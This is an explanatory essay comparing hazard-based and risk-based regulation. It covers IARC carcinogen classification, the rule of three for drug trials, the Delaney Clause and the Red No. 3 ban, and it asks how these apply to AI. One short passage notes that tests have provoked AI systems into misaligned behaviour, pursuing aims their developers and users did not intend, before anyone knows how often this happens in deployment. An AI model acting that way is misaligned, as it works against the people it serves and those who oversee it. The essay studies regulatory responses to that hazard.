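# Regulating on an identified hazard before the risk is measured: carcinogens, medicines and misaligned AI

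## Hazard, risk and why human data come late

Regulators often learn that a product can cause harm years before anyone knows how often it does. For example, a feeding study finds tumours in rats, or doctors in several hospitals report the same unusual liver failure in patients on the same new drug. Agencies that control chemicals and medicines have had to decide what to do at that stage for decades, and they have not all made the same choice. Governments now face the same decision with artificial intelligence, because some AI systems have acted in tests in ways their developers did not intend.

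This section distinguishes hazard from risk, two words people often use as synonyms. A hazard is anything that can cause harm under some conditions, regardless of how likely it is to do so. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm at people's actual level of exposure. In the European Food Safety Authority's *Hazard vs. Risk*, a shark in the sea is a hazard, and swimming with it is a risk. Someone who stays on the beach is not exposed to the shark, so it poses no risk to them even though it is still a hazard.

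Cogliano, Baan and colleagues (2004), in *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation*, point out that a cancer hazard exists even where current exposures suggest little or no risk, since accidents and unforeseen uses can still expose people. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* describes hazard identification as separating zero risk from non-zero risk, and quantitative risk assessment as then estimating the size of any non-zero risk. A finding of hazard alone is therefore consistent with harm to one exposed person in ten or to one in ten million.

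### Four steps from hazard to risk

The usual account of how to get from one to the other dates from 1983. Congress had asked for a study of how federal agencies judged the dangers of chemicals, after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, separated risk assessment, which describes the health effects of an exposure, from risk management, in which an agency weighs its options and chooses one. It divided risk assessment into four steps:

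- **Hazard identification:** deciding whether a substance causes a particular health effect at all.
- **Dose-response assessment:** working out how the probability of that effect changes with the amount of exposure.
- **Exposure assessment:** establishing how much of the substance people meet, before or after any controls.
- **Risk characterization:** combining the earlier results into a description of the human risk, often with a number, and of the uncertainty around it.

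Suppose a solvent causes tumours in mice, which completes the first step. If further work suggests that a working lifetime at a given concentration gives one person in 1,000 cancer, and 50,000 workers breathe that concentration, the fourth step yields an estimate of about 50 cancers. If either figure is missing, no estimate is possible, although the solvent is just as hazardous.

The second step is usually the weakest. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies' report, notes that the largest animal study then on record used 24,000 animals, but its design allowed it to measure only the dose producing a 1% rise in tumours. Agencies often worry about smaller risks, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. To estimate these, assessors have to extrapolate from one or two high-dose results. Several mathematical curves fit such results about equally well but give very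 different answers at low doses. Assessors therefore fall back on biological plausibility to choose a curve, and the finished risk estimate may rest on a judgement that no experiment has checked.

From the start, the committee's four-step scheme allowed agencies to regulate on hazard alone. The committee observed that an assessment might stop after the first step because the agency had found no adverse effect or because it chose to regulate without further analysis, "for reasons of policy or statutory mandate".

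### What each kind of evidence can show

An animal bioassay exposes animals, usually rodents, to a substance and compares the tumours or other harm they develop with those in unexposed controls. In the standard design of the early 1980s, one group received the highest dose the animals could tolerate, a second group half of that, and a third nothing. High doses give a small experiment its best chance of detecting an effect. But they may overwhelm defences that can cope with low doses, and rodents may break the chemical down differently from people. The National Academies committee accepted that some animal results are of doubtful relevance to humans, but judged the tests generally reliable indicators of carcinogenic properties. Results are most persuasive when they recur in both sexes and in several strains and species, and when the effect increases with dose. On its own, a positive bioassay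 shows that a substance can cause cancer in a mammal, but it does not measure the rate in humans.

Animal tests give little warning of some harms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed medicines that had caused severe liver injury in patients, and reported in *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) that, with few exceptions such as acetaminophen (paracetamol), these drugs had not shown clear liver toxicity in animals. The injuries seemed to depend on individual susceptibilities that nobody had yet characterized.

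Mechanistic evidence concerns the biological process by which an agent could cause harm. It includes quick laboratory tests of whether a chemical causes mutations. These are useful for screening but, in the committee's view, rarely if ever enough to establish a carcinogen without a positive animal study. Mechanistic evidence is more useful for interpreting other evidence, for example by showing whether the process behind a rat tumour also operates in people. It can also mislead, partly because strong evidence for one mechanism cannot rule out a second that researchers have studied less. Cogliano and colleagues cite 1,3-butadiene, an industrial chemical for which plausible mechanistic arguments led at the same time to opposite conclusions about whether it causes cancer in humans.

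A case report describes harm in one person or a few people after an exposure, with no comparison group. Its strength as evidence depends on how often the same harm occurs without the exposure. The FDA explains in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) that severe liver-cell injury and aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, so rarely occur spontaneously that a well-documented case with no likely alternative cause is a signal of concern even without controls. A sudden death in a patient with heart disease does not carry the same weight, because some of these patients die suddenly on any treatment. Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues (2026) recount in *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* that daughters of women who took the hormone drug diethylstilbestrol in pregnancy developed, at young ages, a very rare cancer of the vagina and cervix, and that this rarity helped to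 establish the cause. Case reports don't show how many people were exposed, so ten reports might come from a thousand users or from ten million.

Epidemiology compares how often disease occurs in groups of people with different exposures. It is the only one of these sources that measures harm in people at the doses they actually encounter. A cohort study follows exposed and unexposed people over time and counts how many in each group fall ill. A case-control study compares the past exposures of people who are already ill with those of healthy people. Either can mislead if the groups also differ in smoking, income or something else that affects the disease. Good studies still provide the most convincing evidence about human risk, and sometimes a human dose-response relationship.

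### Why epidemiology arrives last

The first reason human data come late is that people must be exposed to something before anyone can study its effects on them. The latent period between exposure and cancer is usually 20 years or more, so an informative cancer study of a factory chemical introduced today might not appear until the late 2040s, and workers would have been breathing the chemical throughout. Cogliano and colleagues conclude that many years of preventable exposure pass before such studies become available, and they regard animal studies as generally the best means of assessing potential risks in the meantime. The 1983 committee did not want society to release new substances "only to discover years later that they were powerful carcinogenic agents".

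Rare outcomes cause a further delay, even when the exposure began long ago. Epidemiologists find it hard to detect a carcinogen unless the risk is high or the cancer unusual, because a modest increase in a common disease is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. When the disease is rare, they have too few cases to study. Researchers studying childhood cancer, for example, have enrolled mothers and babies in cohorts and carefully recorded their exposures, but few of the children develop any given cancer. According to Pasqual and colleagues, statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, therefore stays low even when teams pool their cohorts.

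Case-control studies find enough patients but have to reconstruct past exposures. Parents of a child with leukaemia may try harder than other parents to remember exposure to petrol fumes or pesticides, which can create a false association. Researchers have tried to avoid this recall bias by measuring the distance from the family's address to the nearest petrol station, though they often lack a full history of where the family lived. Blood spots that hospitals keep from newborn screening show exposure before the diagnosis, but only at a single moment. Unlike recall bias, measurement errors that affect sick and healthy children alike tend to weaken a real association, so poor exposure records can make a harmful agent look harmless.

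The National Academies committee found in 1983 that epidemiologists had not studied most chemicals in the environment.

### What a clean trial leaves open

This problem also affects medicines, even though companies test them on people before sale. The trials are small compared with the population that will later take the drug, so they can miss rare harms.

If a drug harms a proportion *p* of those who take it, the chance that none of the *n* people who take it in a trial is harmed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably possible after a trial in which no one was harmed. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to 3/*n* for all but small trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering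 and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting operations with no complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients.

A trial of 3,000 people could have no cases even if the harm affects 1 person in 1,000. At that rate, about one such trial in twenty would have no cases, and 1,000 of a million later users would be injured.

Many trial programmes are smaller. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, looked at 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and counted the people who had received at least one dose of each before approval. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The table applies the rule to those numbers.

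| People studied, with no case of the harm | Highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 333 (median orphan medicine) | about 1 in 110 |
| 1,787 (median ordinary medicine) | about 1 in 600 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row matters because, according to the FDA, most drugs withdrawn for liver toxicity had caused death or a transplant in at most 1 in 10,000 patients. At that rate, a company would need to treat and observe about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

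Trials also provide little evidence about long-term use. For long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life, the FDA and its international counterparts have generally recommended 1,500 subjects, only 100 of whom need to take the drug for a year. If a harm appears only after a year, only those 100 could reveal it, and even if none of them is harmed, the true rate could still be 3 in 100. Ingenol mebutate (Picato), a gel for sun-damaged skin, is an extreme case. Bouwman and colleagues found that 1,165 people had used it before approval, none for more than three days. The company withdrew it in 2020, after evidence linked it to skin cancer.

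Regulators can sometimes better estimate the risk of a serious event by watching for a milder, more common one that can lead to it. The FDA looks for patients whose blood tests show both damaged liver cells and a reduced ability to clear bilirubin, a waste pigment, with no other explanation. Roughly one in ten such patients dies or needs a transplant. If none appears among 3,000 well-observed subjects, the FDA infers that the warning sign occurs in at most 1 in 1,000 people, and so death or transplant in at most about 1 in 10,000. Trials of the blood-pressure drug dilevalol produced two such patients in about 1,000 exposures. The United States did not approve the drug, and a later study in Portugal, where it was on sale, found fatal liver injury. Regulators can use this method only if they already know how often the milder event leads to the serious one.

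The rule of three works only if the harm would be noticed and hardly ever occurs without the drug. In a trial with 3,000 people in each arm and a background heart attack rate of 1%, about 30 people in the untreated arm would have a heart attack. A drug that added 1 case per 1,000 would raise the count in the treated arm to about 33. That increase would be hard to distinguish from chance, which commonly shifts a count of 30 by five or six.

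The upper bound is also not an estimate of the likely rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on the statistics of events that have not yet happened, warns that such bounds can backfire when analysts, trying to be cautious, use them in later decisions. An agency that treated 3/*n* as the expected harm would rate a drug more dangerous simply because fewer people had tried it. The paper recommends using everything already known, such as the record of similar drugs, and stating the full range of uncertainty.

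### The question for AI, and three answers

For AI systems, the harm considered here is misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A test that provokes a misaligned behaviour establishes a hazard. The risk depends on how much damage each occurrence does and on the deployment rate, which is how often the behaviour occurs per conversation, task or hour of ordinary use. A developer can know that a system is capable of the behaviour without knowing this rate.

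There are three broad positions on what a regulator should do when a hazard has been identified but the risk has not been measured. The first is to restrict a product once there is good evidence that it can cause serious harm. The second is to wait, and restrict the product only when regulators can estimate how much harm it does at the exposures people have. The third is to restrict it provisionally while researchers gather the missing evidence, with a duty to review the restriction.

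## How IARC classifies cancer hazards without measuring risk

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), publishes the best-known list of things that can cause cancer. The list covers chemicals, viruses, radiation, medicines, occupations and habits such as smoking, all of which IARC calls agents. For each agent, IARC asks a panel of outside experts to judge how strong the evidence is that it can cause cancer in people, but not to estimate how many cancers the agent causes. This work is hazard identification, the first step in the four-step scheme of 1983, and other bodies carry out the later steps.

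Soon after its founding in 1965, IARC began receiving requests for a list of carcinogens. As Saracci and Schubauer-Berigan recount in *Evolution of the IARC Monographs Preamble*, the head of its chemical carcinogenesis unit, Lorenzo Tomatis, concluded that nobody could draw up such a list without first assembling all the evidence on each substance. The first volume of the resulting series, the IARC Monographs, appeared in 1972, after twelve scientists met for five days to evaluate 19 chemicals. They had no agreed way to combine animal and human results, so they summarized the two separately. A special group introduced the numbered categories in 1979. The current rules are in the Preamble to the Monographs, which IARC (2019) adopted in its present form after a general revision.

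### From the choice of an agent to the vote

About every five years, IARC convenes an advisory group to recommend agents for review. Scientists, government agencies and members of the public can nominate agents. IARC then chooses from the recommended agents, considering whether enough research exists and how much each review would matter to public health. It can also add an agent at short notice if a new hazard seems urgent.

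About a year before each meeting, IARC announces the agent and calls for data and experts. It selects the members of the Working Group, the panel that will evaluate the agent, for their knowledge of the subject and lack of conflicts of interest. Two months before the meeting, it publishes their names and declared interests so outsiders can point out conflicts it has missed. Members receive travel expenses but no fee. Early panels sometimes had as few as 10 members, and recent ones have had up to 30.

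Other people attend, but only Working Group members evaluate the agent. An expert with a conflict of interest may attend as an "invited specialist" to share knowledge, but may not write about the cancer data. Health agencies can send representatives, and a few observers may watch. IARC staff search the literature, take notes and explain the rules.

The panel relies almost entirely on published studies. It considers a company's unpublished tests of a pesticide or medicine only if the company makes them public in enough detail for others to judge their quality and check for selective reporting. Before the meeting, members divide into four subgroups (exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals, and mechanisms) and draft summaries of the studies. Someone with no connection to a study must write or review its summary.

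The meeting lasts about eight days. The subgroups first revise their drafts and propose a grade for the evidence they reviewed. The full panel then debates and adopts the grades, and the chair proposes an overall classification. IARC asks for consensus, meaning broad agreement rather than unanimity, and the chair may poll the members if agreement is not apparent. Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *IARC Monographs*, describe this last stage as an often unanimous vote. They write that disagreements typically concern two neighbouring categories, and that dissenters can have their reasoning published.

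### Grading the three kinds of evidence

The Working Group first grades the human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately.

In assessing human studies, the panel mainly considers whether something other than the agent could explain an association with cancer. Evidence is "sufficient" if the panel can rule out chance, bias and confounding (other differences between the groups, such as smoking) with reasonable confidence. Evidence is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the panel cannot rule out the alternatives. It is "inadequate" if the studies are too poor, imprecise or inconsistent to support a conclusion, or if there are none.

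A fourth grade, "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity", requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of exposures people encounter and consistently find no association with cancer. Even then, IARC notes that a very small risk remains possible.

Animal evidence has the same four grades. For a grade of "sufficient", the agent must usually increase malignant tumours, or a suitable combination of malignant and benign ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-conducted study can be enough if it finds the effect in both sexes. In exceptional cases, one study in one sex is enough, for example if the tumours are of a very unusual type or appear at many sites. Evidence is "limited" if, for example, only benign tumours increase, or if the only positive result is a single experiment that does not meet these criteria. The grade suggesting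 no effect requires well-conducted studies that find none in both sexes of at least two species.

Mechanistic evidence can be "strong", "limited" or "inadequate". It is strong if results agree across several experimental systems and fit together overall. It is limited if the studies cover a narrow range of tests or contradict one another without explanation. The panel also has to specify what the strong evidence shows:

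- that the agent belongs to the same class, by its mechanism, as something already in Group 1 or 2A;
- that it has key characteristics of carcinogens, either in exposed people, in human cells or tissues, or only in experimental systems such as laboratory animals;
- that it causes tumours in animals by a process that does not operate in humans, which makes those tumours less relevant.

The ten key characteristics come from a 2016 review of agents that IARC had already placed in Group 1. The reviewers found that these agents caused cancer in many different ways but often shared certain properties. According to their list, a carcinogen may:

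1. be electrophilic, meaning that it readily reacts with molecules such as DNA, or turn into something electrophilic in the body;
2. be genotoxic, meaning that it damages genetic material;
3. interfere with DNA repair or make the genome unstable;
4. cause epigenetic changes, which alter the activity of genes without changing their sequence;
5. cause oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive oxygen compounds that can damage cells;
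6. cause chronic inflammation;
7. suppress the immune system;
8. act through receptors, the proteins by which cells respond to hormones and other signals;
9. immortalize cells, so that they go on dividing indefinitely;
10. change how cells multiply, die or obtain nutrients.

The list of key characteristics gives panels a common way to search for evidence, instead of considering only the mechanism researchers favour. This partly addresses conflicts like the one over 1,3-butadiene. Some characteristics are more informative than others. For example, some substances that do not cause cancer also produce oxidative stress, so IARC tells panels to interpret it cautiously unless other characteristics accompany it.

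### Which combinations lead to which group

The panel combines the three grades to place the agent in one of four groups. Group 1 means "carcinogenic to humans", Group 2A "probably carcinogenic", Group 2B "possibly carcinogenic" and Group 3 "not classifiable". The table gives the rules. "Key characteristics" in the third column means strong evidence that the agent has them.

| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
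|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Key characteristics in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Key characteristics in human cells or experimental systems, or weaker evidence | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Key characteristics in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Key characteristics in any system | 2A |
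| Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong evidence of same class as a Group 1 or 2A agent | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Key characteristics in experimental systems only, or weaker evidence | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Key characteristics in any system | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 2B |
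| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 3 |
| Any other combination | | | 3 |

Convincing human evidence is enough for Group 1 even if animal studies are missing or poor. IARC's *Opium Consumption* (2021) reports sufficient evidence that opium causes cancers of the bladder, larynx and lung in people, but inadequate evidence that it causes cancer in animals. Convincing animal evidence alone leads only to Group 2B.

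IARC assigns an agent to a group based on the cancer for which the human evidence is strongest. In 2025 a Working Group placed automotive gasoline in Group 1 because there was sufficient evidence that it causes bladder cancer and acute myeloid leukaemia in adults. Pasqual and colleagues explain that the evidence was only limited for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in children. Someone who knows only that gasoline is in Group 1 can't tell which of these cancers it is known to cause.

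IARC often places an agent in Group 3 because nobody has studied it enough, so the classification does not mean that the agent is safe. An earlier version of the scheme also had a Group 4 for agents that probably do not cause cancer, but by 2015 it contained only one agent. The 2019 rules have no Group 4. If the evidence suggests that an agent does not cause cancer, the panel can state in its Group 3 evaluation that the agent is well studied and that there is no evidence of carcinogenic activity.

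In exceptional cases, a panel may choose a different group from the one the rules indicate, as long as it explains why.

The 2019 revision gave mechanistic evidence more weight. Under the previous procedure, panels reached a preliminary classification from human and animal studies, then considered whether mechanistic evidence justified changing it. *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity*, a paper on how IARC weighs causal evidence, says the revision's main innovation was perhaps to put mechanistic studies on a par with human and animal studies.

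### Classifying cannabis smoking

On 4 December 2026, for example, IARC announced its classification of cannabis smoking, which it had never evaluated before. Its advisory group had recommended the review mainly because several studies had associated cannabis smoking with testicular germ cell tumours, the most common cancers in males aged 15 to 35. IARC's *Volume 143 Preliminary List of Agents* (2025) gave notice of the review on 20 October 2025, over a year before the meeting in Lyon on 3–10 November 2026.

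According to *Fumar cannabis es “probablemente cancerígeno”, según una nueva revisión de la OMS* (Cazeneuve, 2026), the panel first defined the agent as minimally processed cannabis plant material that people burn and inhale, such as flowers, leaves and resin. The definition included material of any strength, for medical or non-medical use. It excluded vaporizers, oils and extracts, so the result does not apply to them.

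The 20 members, from 10 countries, then graded the evidence. Reuters (2026, *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says*) reports that they found limited evidence that cannabis smoke causes testicular cancer in people, meaning they considered a causal link credible but could not rule out chance, bias or confounding. They also found strong evidence that the smoke causes biological changes associated with cancer.

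The panel put cannabis smoking in Group 2A because the human evidence was limited and the evidence of key characteristics was strong. It would have gone in Group 1 if the animal evidence had been sufficient and the mechanistic evidence had come from exposed people, so under the ordinary rules at least one of those conditions must not have been met. If the animal and mechanistic evidence had both been weak, the same human studies would have put it in Group 2B. If better studies rule out the other explanations for the testicular cancers, cannabis smoking will move to Group 1 regardless of the laboratory evidence.

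None of these steps required the panel to estimate how many smokers develop the disease. Cazeneuve reports that the finding does not establish how the risk changes with dose, frequency or years of use. The classification therefore does not distinguish between a person who smokes cannabis once a year and one who smokes it every day.

### Ethylene oxide and TCDD

Until 1991, an agent could enter Group 1 only if the human evidence was sufficient. That year, a Working Group added an exception for agents with weaker human evidence, if there was sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence in exposed people that the agent acts through a relevant mechanism of carcinogenicity. The second row of the table shows this exception, which still applies.

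IARC used it in 1994 for ethylene oxide, a gas that manufacturers use to make other chemicals and hospitals use to sterilize equipment. Ethylene oxide is genotoxic and causes tumours in other mammals. The panel also had evidence that exposed workers had genetic damage, which is an early part of the process that leads to cancer, but studies of cancer among such workers were less conclusive.

Later human studies have linked ethylene oxide to lymphoid cancers and breast cancer but have not ruled out other explanations. When Loomis, Guha and colleagues (2018) reviewed IARC's classifications up to October 2017 in *Identifying occupational carcinogens*, ethylene oxide still lacked sufficient human evidence for any cancer. A regulator who had insisted on such evidence would still have been waiting 23 years after the classification. The lack of sufficient evidence does not show that the panel was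 wrong, because a modest increase in these cancers would be hard to detect. It is also compatible with a small risk at the doses workers have received.

IARC placed TCDD, the most studied dioxin, in Group 1 in 1997. TCDD is a by-product of some chemical manufacturing and of burning waste, and workers have also been exposed to it when handling herbicides. It acts mainly by binding to a receptor that people and laboratory animals share, which helped persuade the panel that the animal tumours were relevant to humans.

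By the time Loomis and colleagues compiled their list, IARC had judged the human evidence on TCDD sufficient, and researchers had data relating the amount of exposure to the amount of cancer. The increase was in all cancers combined, however, whereas most chemicals on the list have sufficient evidence for particular organs, such as the bladder or lung. The later studies therefore supported the 1997 decision but did not identify a cancer characteristic of TCDD.

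Classifications like these are a minority. Loomis and colleagues counted 70 Group 1 agents for which IARC's volumes mentioned exposure at work. Of these, 63 had sufficient human evidence. The other seven, including ethylene oxide, neutron radiation and benzo[a]pyrene (a product of incomplete burning), were in Group 1 because of mechanistic evidence. Two cases cannot show how often early animal findings are later confirmed in people.

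### Strength of evidence and size of risk

The groups rank agents by how sure the experts are that they can cause cancer, not by potency, which is how much cancer a given dose causes. Suppose one chemical gives cancer to 1 in 10 exposed workers and another to 1 in 10,000. If good studies establish both effects, both chemicals belong in Group 1. A third chemical might be more dangerous than either but remain in Group 2B because only animal studies of it exist.

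IARC uses "probably" to indicate stronger evidence than "possibly", and says that neither term has quantitative significance. "Strong" mechanistic evidence likewise refers to the quality of the evidence, not the strength of the effect. Panels sometimes report how risk rose with exposure in the human studies they reviewed, but IARC does not let them extrapolate to lower doses or from animals to people. It classifies agents even when the risk looks low in some settings, because many people may have small exposures and because exposure levels in many populations are unknown.

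For most of its history, the IARC Monographs series had a title that suggested it evaluated risk. The title first referred to "the evaluation of carcinogenic risk of chemicals to man". IARC replaced "man" with "humans" in 1978 and dropped "of chemicals" in 1988, but it kept the word "risk". In a note in a 2006 volume, IARC explained that the Monographs evaluated hazards "despite the historical presence of the word 'risks' in the title". In 2019 it changed the title to *Identification of Carcinogenic Hazards to Humans*. Saracci and Schubauer-Berigan say that this describes what the programme had been doing since the beginning.

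According to Pasqual and colleagues, IARC had placed 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A and 329 in Group 2B by October 2026. Adding cannabis smoking would bring Group 2A to 99. In 2015 the totals were 114, 69 and 283, with 504 agents in Group 3.

IARC has not revised the Preamble since 2019, but its practice has developed. The panels that evaluated gasoline and human cytomegalovirus, a common virus, in 2025 followed a workflow for checking how well each human study had measured exposure. Publication also seems to be taking longer. The Preamble sets a target of publishing the full volume about nine months after the meeting, but Reuters reports that the cannabis volume will take 12 to 16 months. A summary has already appeared in *The Lancet Oncology*.

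### The dispute over labels and panels

Critics complain that IARC's labels mislead the public. In everyday speech, "probably carcinogenic" can sound like a prediction that a user will probably get cancer. People may also assume that everything in Group 1 is about as dangerous as tobacco.

News coverage of the cannabis finding gives some support to this complaint. An article by Tzur (2026) for Israel National News was headlined "WHO: Cannabis causes cancer", although the panel had chosen "probably" because the human evidence did not establish this. But Reuters included IARC's explanation that its classifications do not estimate the likelihood of cancer at a particular level of use, and Cazeneuve quoted an oncologist, Diego Kaen, who stressed "probably" and said that not everyone who smokes cannabis will develop cancer. The need for such explanations suggests that the labels alone are not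 clear enough.

In the best-known defence of IARC, Pearce and colleagues, a group of more than 100 scientists, answered a different accusation. Critics had claimed that panels overlooked weaknesses in studies, that members were biased, and that IARC consequently classified too many agents as carcinogens. None of the scientists worked for IARC at the time, but many had served on its panels. The sharpest dispute of this kind, over the weedkiller glyphosate, came just afterwards.

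They pointed out that panels had placed fewer than one in five agents in Groups 1 and 2A, even though IARC reviews only agents that someone already suspects. More than half were in Group 3. These figures show that panels do not simply approve every suspicion. They are weaker evidence that the panels' positive decisions are correct, because panels can place an agent in Group 3 merely for lack of studies.

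Pearce and colleagues also argued that panels rarely depend on a single mistaken study. The panels look for the same result in different populations and study designs, which are unlikely to share biases, and compare it with laboratory evidence. Pearce and colleagues thought that epidemiologists may miss real effects more often than they report false ones, because small studies and poor exposure records tend to hide an association.

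They were mistaken in writing that no panel had ever reversed a Group 1 classification. They cited IARC's 2008–2009 review of every agent in the group, but Saracci and Schubauer-Berigan record that this review moved human papillomavirus type 66 to a lower group. One demotion among more than 100 agents still suggests that Group 1 classifications are stable. However, the reviewers were applying IARC's own criteria, so this is not an independent test of whether those criteria are right.

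Another criticism is that some members judge their own research. Pearce and colleagues replied that a meeting usually covers several agents, so only a few members will have worked on any one of them, and that these members can answer technical questions. The first point is less persuasive for a meeting on a single agent, such as the one on cannabis smoking. Someone unconnected with a study must lead the discussion of it, which offers some protection, but its authors can still take part in the final decision.

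Pearce and colleagues said of the labels only that hazard identification does not predict the size of a risk. This is correct, but it does not answer the complaint that people misunderstand the labels, which they can do even when a classification is scientifically sound. A clearer label would not address the separate objection that regulators need to know an agent's potency before they restrict it.

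IARC says that identifying a cancer hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", either directly or through a risk assessment. But it makes no recommendations about regulation or legislation, because the options vary between countries and depend on national priorities. Its position is therefore compatible both with restricting an agent as soon as experts identify the hazard and with measuring the risk first.

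## Laws that restrict a product on hazard evidence alone

IARC leaves governments to decide what to do about a carcinogen. For some products, legislators have passed laws that keep a substance off the market once the responsible agency finds that it can cause cancer. The agency does not need to estimate how many people the substance would harm, and under the strictest of these laws, such an estimate cannot change the outcome.

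### The argument for acting on the hazard

Supporters of these laws argue that because a cancer risk in people takes a long time to measure, a regulator who waits for the measurement lets customers and workers serve as test subjects. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, people who eat a dye or breathe a solvent have not agreed to take part, and usually nobody monitors them for side effects.

A small risk may never be measured in people. Suppose 100 million people eat an additive that gives cancer to 1 in 100,000 of them. If about 40% of people develop cancer at some point anyway, the 1,000 cases it causes are scattered over decades among 40 million others, and no epidemiologist could pick them out. A law that required a measured human risk would leave the additive on sale permanently, whereas a feeding study in rats might reveal the hazard within a few years.

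Supporters also distrust exposure estimates. An assessor has to estimate how much of a product people eat, or how often farm workers wear gloves, and these habits vary and change. The company selling the product often has the best data on its use. By choosing favourable assumptions about exposure, or a favourable dose-response curve, it can change the final estimate substantially without misreporting anything. It has less influence over a hazard trigger, because it can dispute the quality of an animal study but can't change the tumour findings by assuming that people eat less of the product. A hazard trigger also saves the agency time, because it can stop after the first of the four steps in risk assessment.

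Another question is whether the seller or the public should bear the burden of proof. The seller earns the profit and can most easily afford the tests. If the public has to prove harm, the seller benefits from a lack of studies because it can keep selling the product in the meantime. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of European Union (EU) policy, explains that consumers must usually prove that a product on the market is dangerous, but that medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions.

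The point about who should pay supports compulsory testing more than it supports a hazard trigger. A risk-based law could also put the burden on sellers, by requiring them to show that the expected harm is negligible. A hazard trigger without compulsory testing would give companies a reason not to look for tumours.

### The Delaney Clause

The best-known hazard-only rule is the Delaney Clause in US food law. Congress applied it to food additives in 1958, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It passed a similar clause for colour additives in 1960.

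The FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025) describes two requirements that a food colour has to meet. The general one is a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from the intended use. To judge this, the FDA assesses risk by considering how much of the colour people are likely to consume, the combined effect of related substances in the diet, and the safety margins that experts apply to animal results.

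The Delaney Clause is the other requirement. For a colour that people swallow, it works as follows:

1. The FDA examines whether the colour induces cancer when people or animals ingest it, or in other tests suitable for judging food additives.
2. If it does, the law deems the colour unsafe, whatever the dose and however few people it might harm.
3. The FDA must then refuse to authorize the colour, or revoke any authorization it has already given.

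The FDA once tried to read an exception into the clause for colours whose cancer risk was negligible. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court rejected this, holding that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". Five years later, another court rejected the same argument from the Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to keep allowing certain pesticides that the law then treated as food additives. The agencies have discretion only in the first step, when they judge whether a study was sound and whether it shows that the additive caused cancer.

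### Red No. 3

The clause's latest important use concerned FD&C Red No. 3, a cherry-red synthetic dye also called erythrosine. Manufacturers have used it mainly in sweets, cakes, frozen desserts and icing, and in some medicines. The United States first permitted it in 1907. In 1969 the FDA permanently listed it for food and swallowed medicines but kept its use in cosmetics and skin medicines on a provisional list.

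The evidence against the dye came from two long-term feeding studies published together in 1987. Male rats that ate the dye at high doses, up to 4%, developed thyroid tumours. The dye appears to raise the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone in the blood. This makes thyroid cells multiply, and some of the growths can become tumours. Rodents are much more sensitive to such hormonal changes than people are. Researchers did not find that the dye caused cancer in female rats, or in mice, gerbils or dogs of either sex.

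In 1990 the FDA concluded that Red No. 3 caused cancer in male rats. It let the dye's provisional listing lapse, which ended its use in cosmetics and skin medicines. But it did not revoke the permanent listing, so American companies could still use the dye in sweets for the next 35 years.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned the FDA about the dye in 2008. In 2022 it submitted a formal petition with 20 other organizations and three individuals, asking the agency to apply the Delaney Clause to the remaining uses. The FDA granted the request in January 2025.

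By then the agency had much more evidence, and most of it was reassuring. Studies in people had not shown that the dye consistently changed thyroid hormones. The FDA estimated in a 2015 memorandum that the heaviest consumers took in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The highest dose without the hormonal effects in male rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day. FDA officials described this as a 210-fold margin, although the two figures give about 143. Either margin is large, but the discrepancy and the ten-year-old estimate give some support to people who distrust exposure calculations.

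The FDA concluded that Red No. 3 met the general, risk-based standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm. It still revoked the dye's authorization "as a matter of law", because the dye counted as unsafe under a separate hazard-based test.

In a notice to the public, the FDA (2025) said that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats "does not occur in humans" and that the available science did not support claims that the dye put people at risk. The FDA was more cautious in its order, which describes the rat tumours as "of limited relevance to humans" and says that nobody has determined the exact mechanism. Experts might reasonably disagree about the remaining doubt, but the Delaney Clause requires a ban either way.

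Companies and others who opposed the ban raised most of the objections a risk assessor would consider: that the dye does not damage DNA, that the rats' doses were too high, that the tumours were irrelevant to people, and that nobody eats enough of the dye to matter. The FDA agreed with several of these points and rejected only the one about the rats' doses on scientific grounds, but none of them affected the result. When one commenter asked the agency to consider alternatives to revoking the listing, it replied that it had no discretion to do so.

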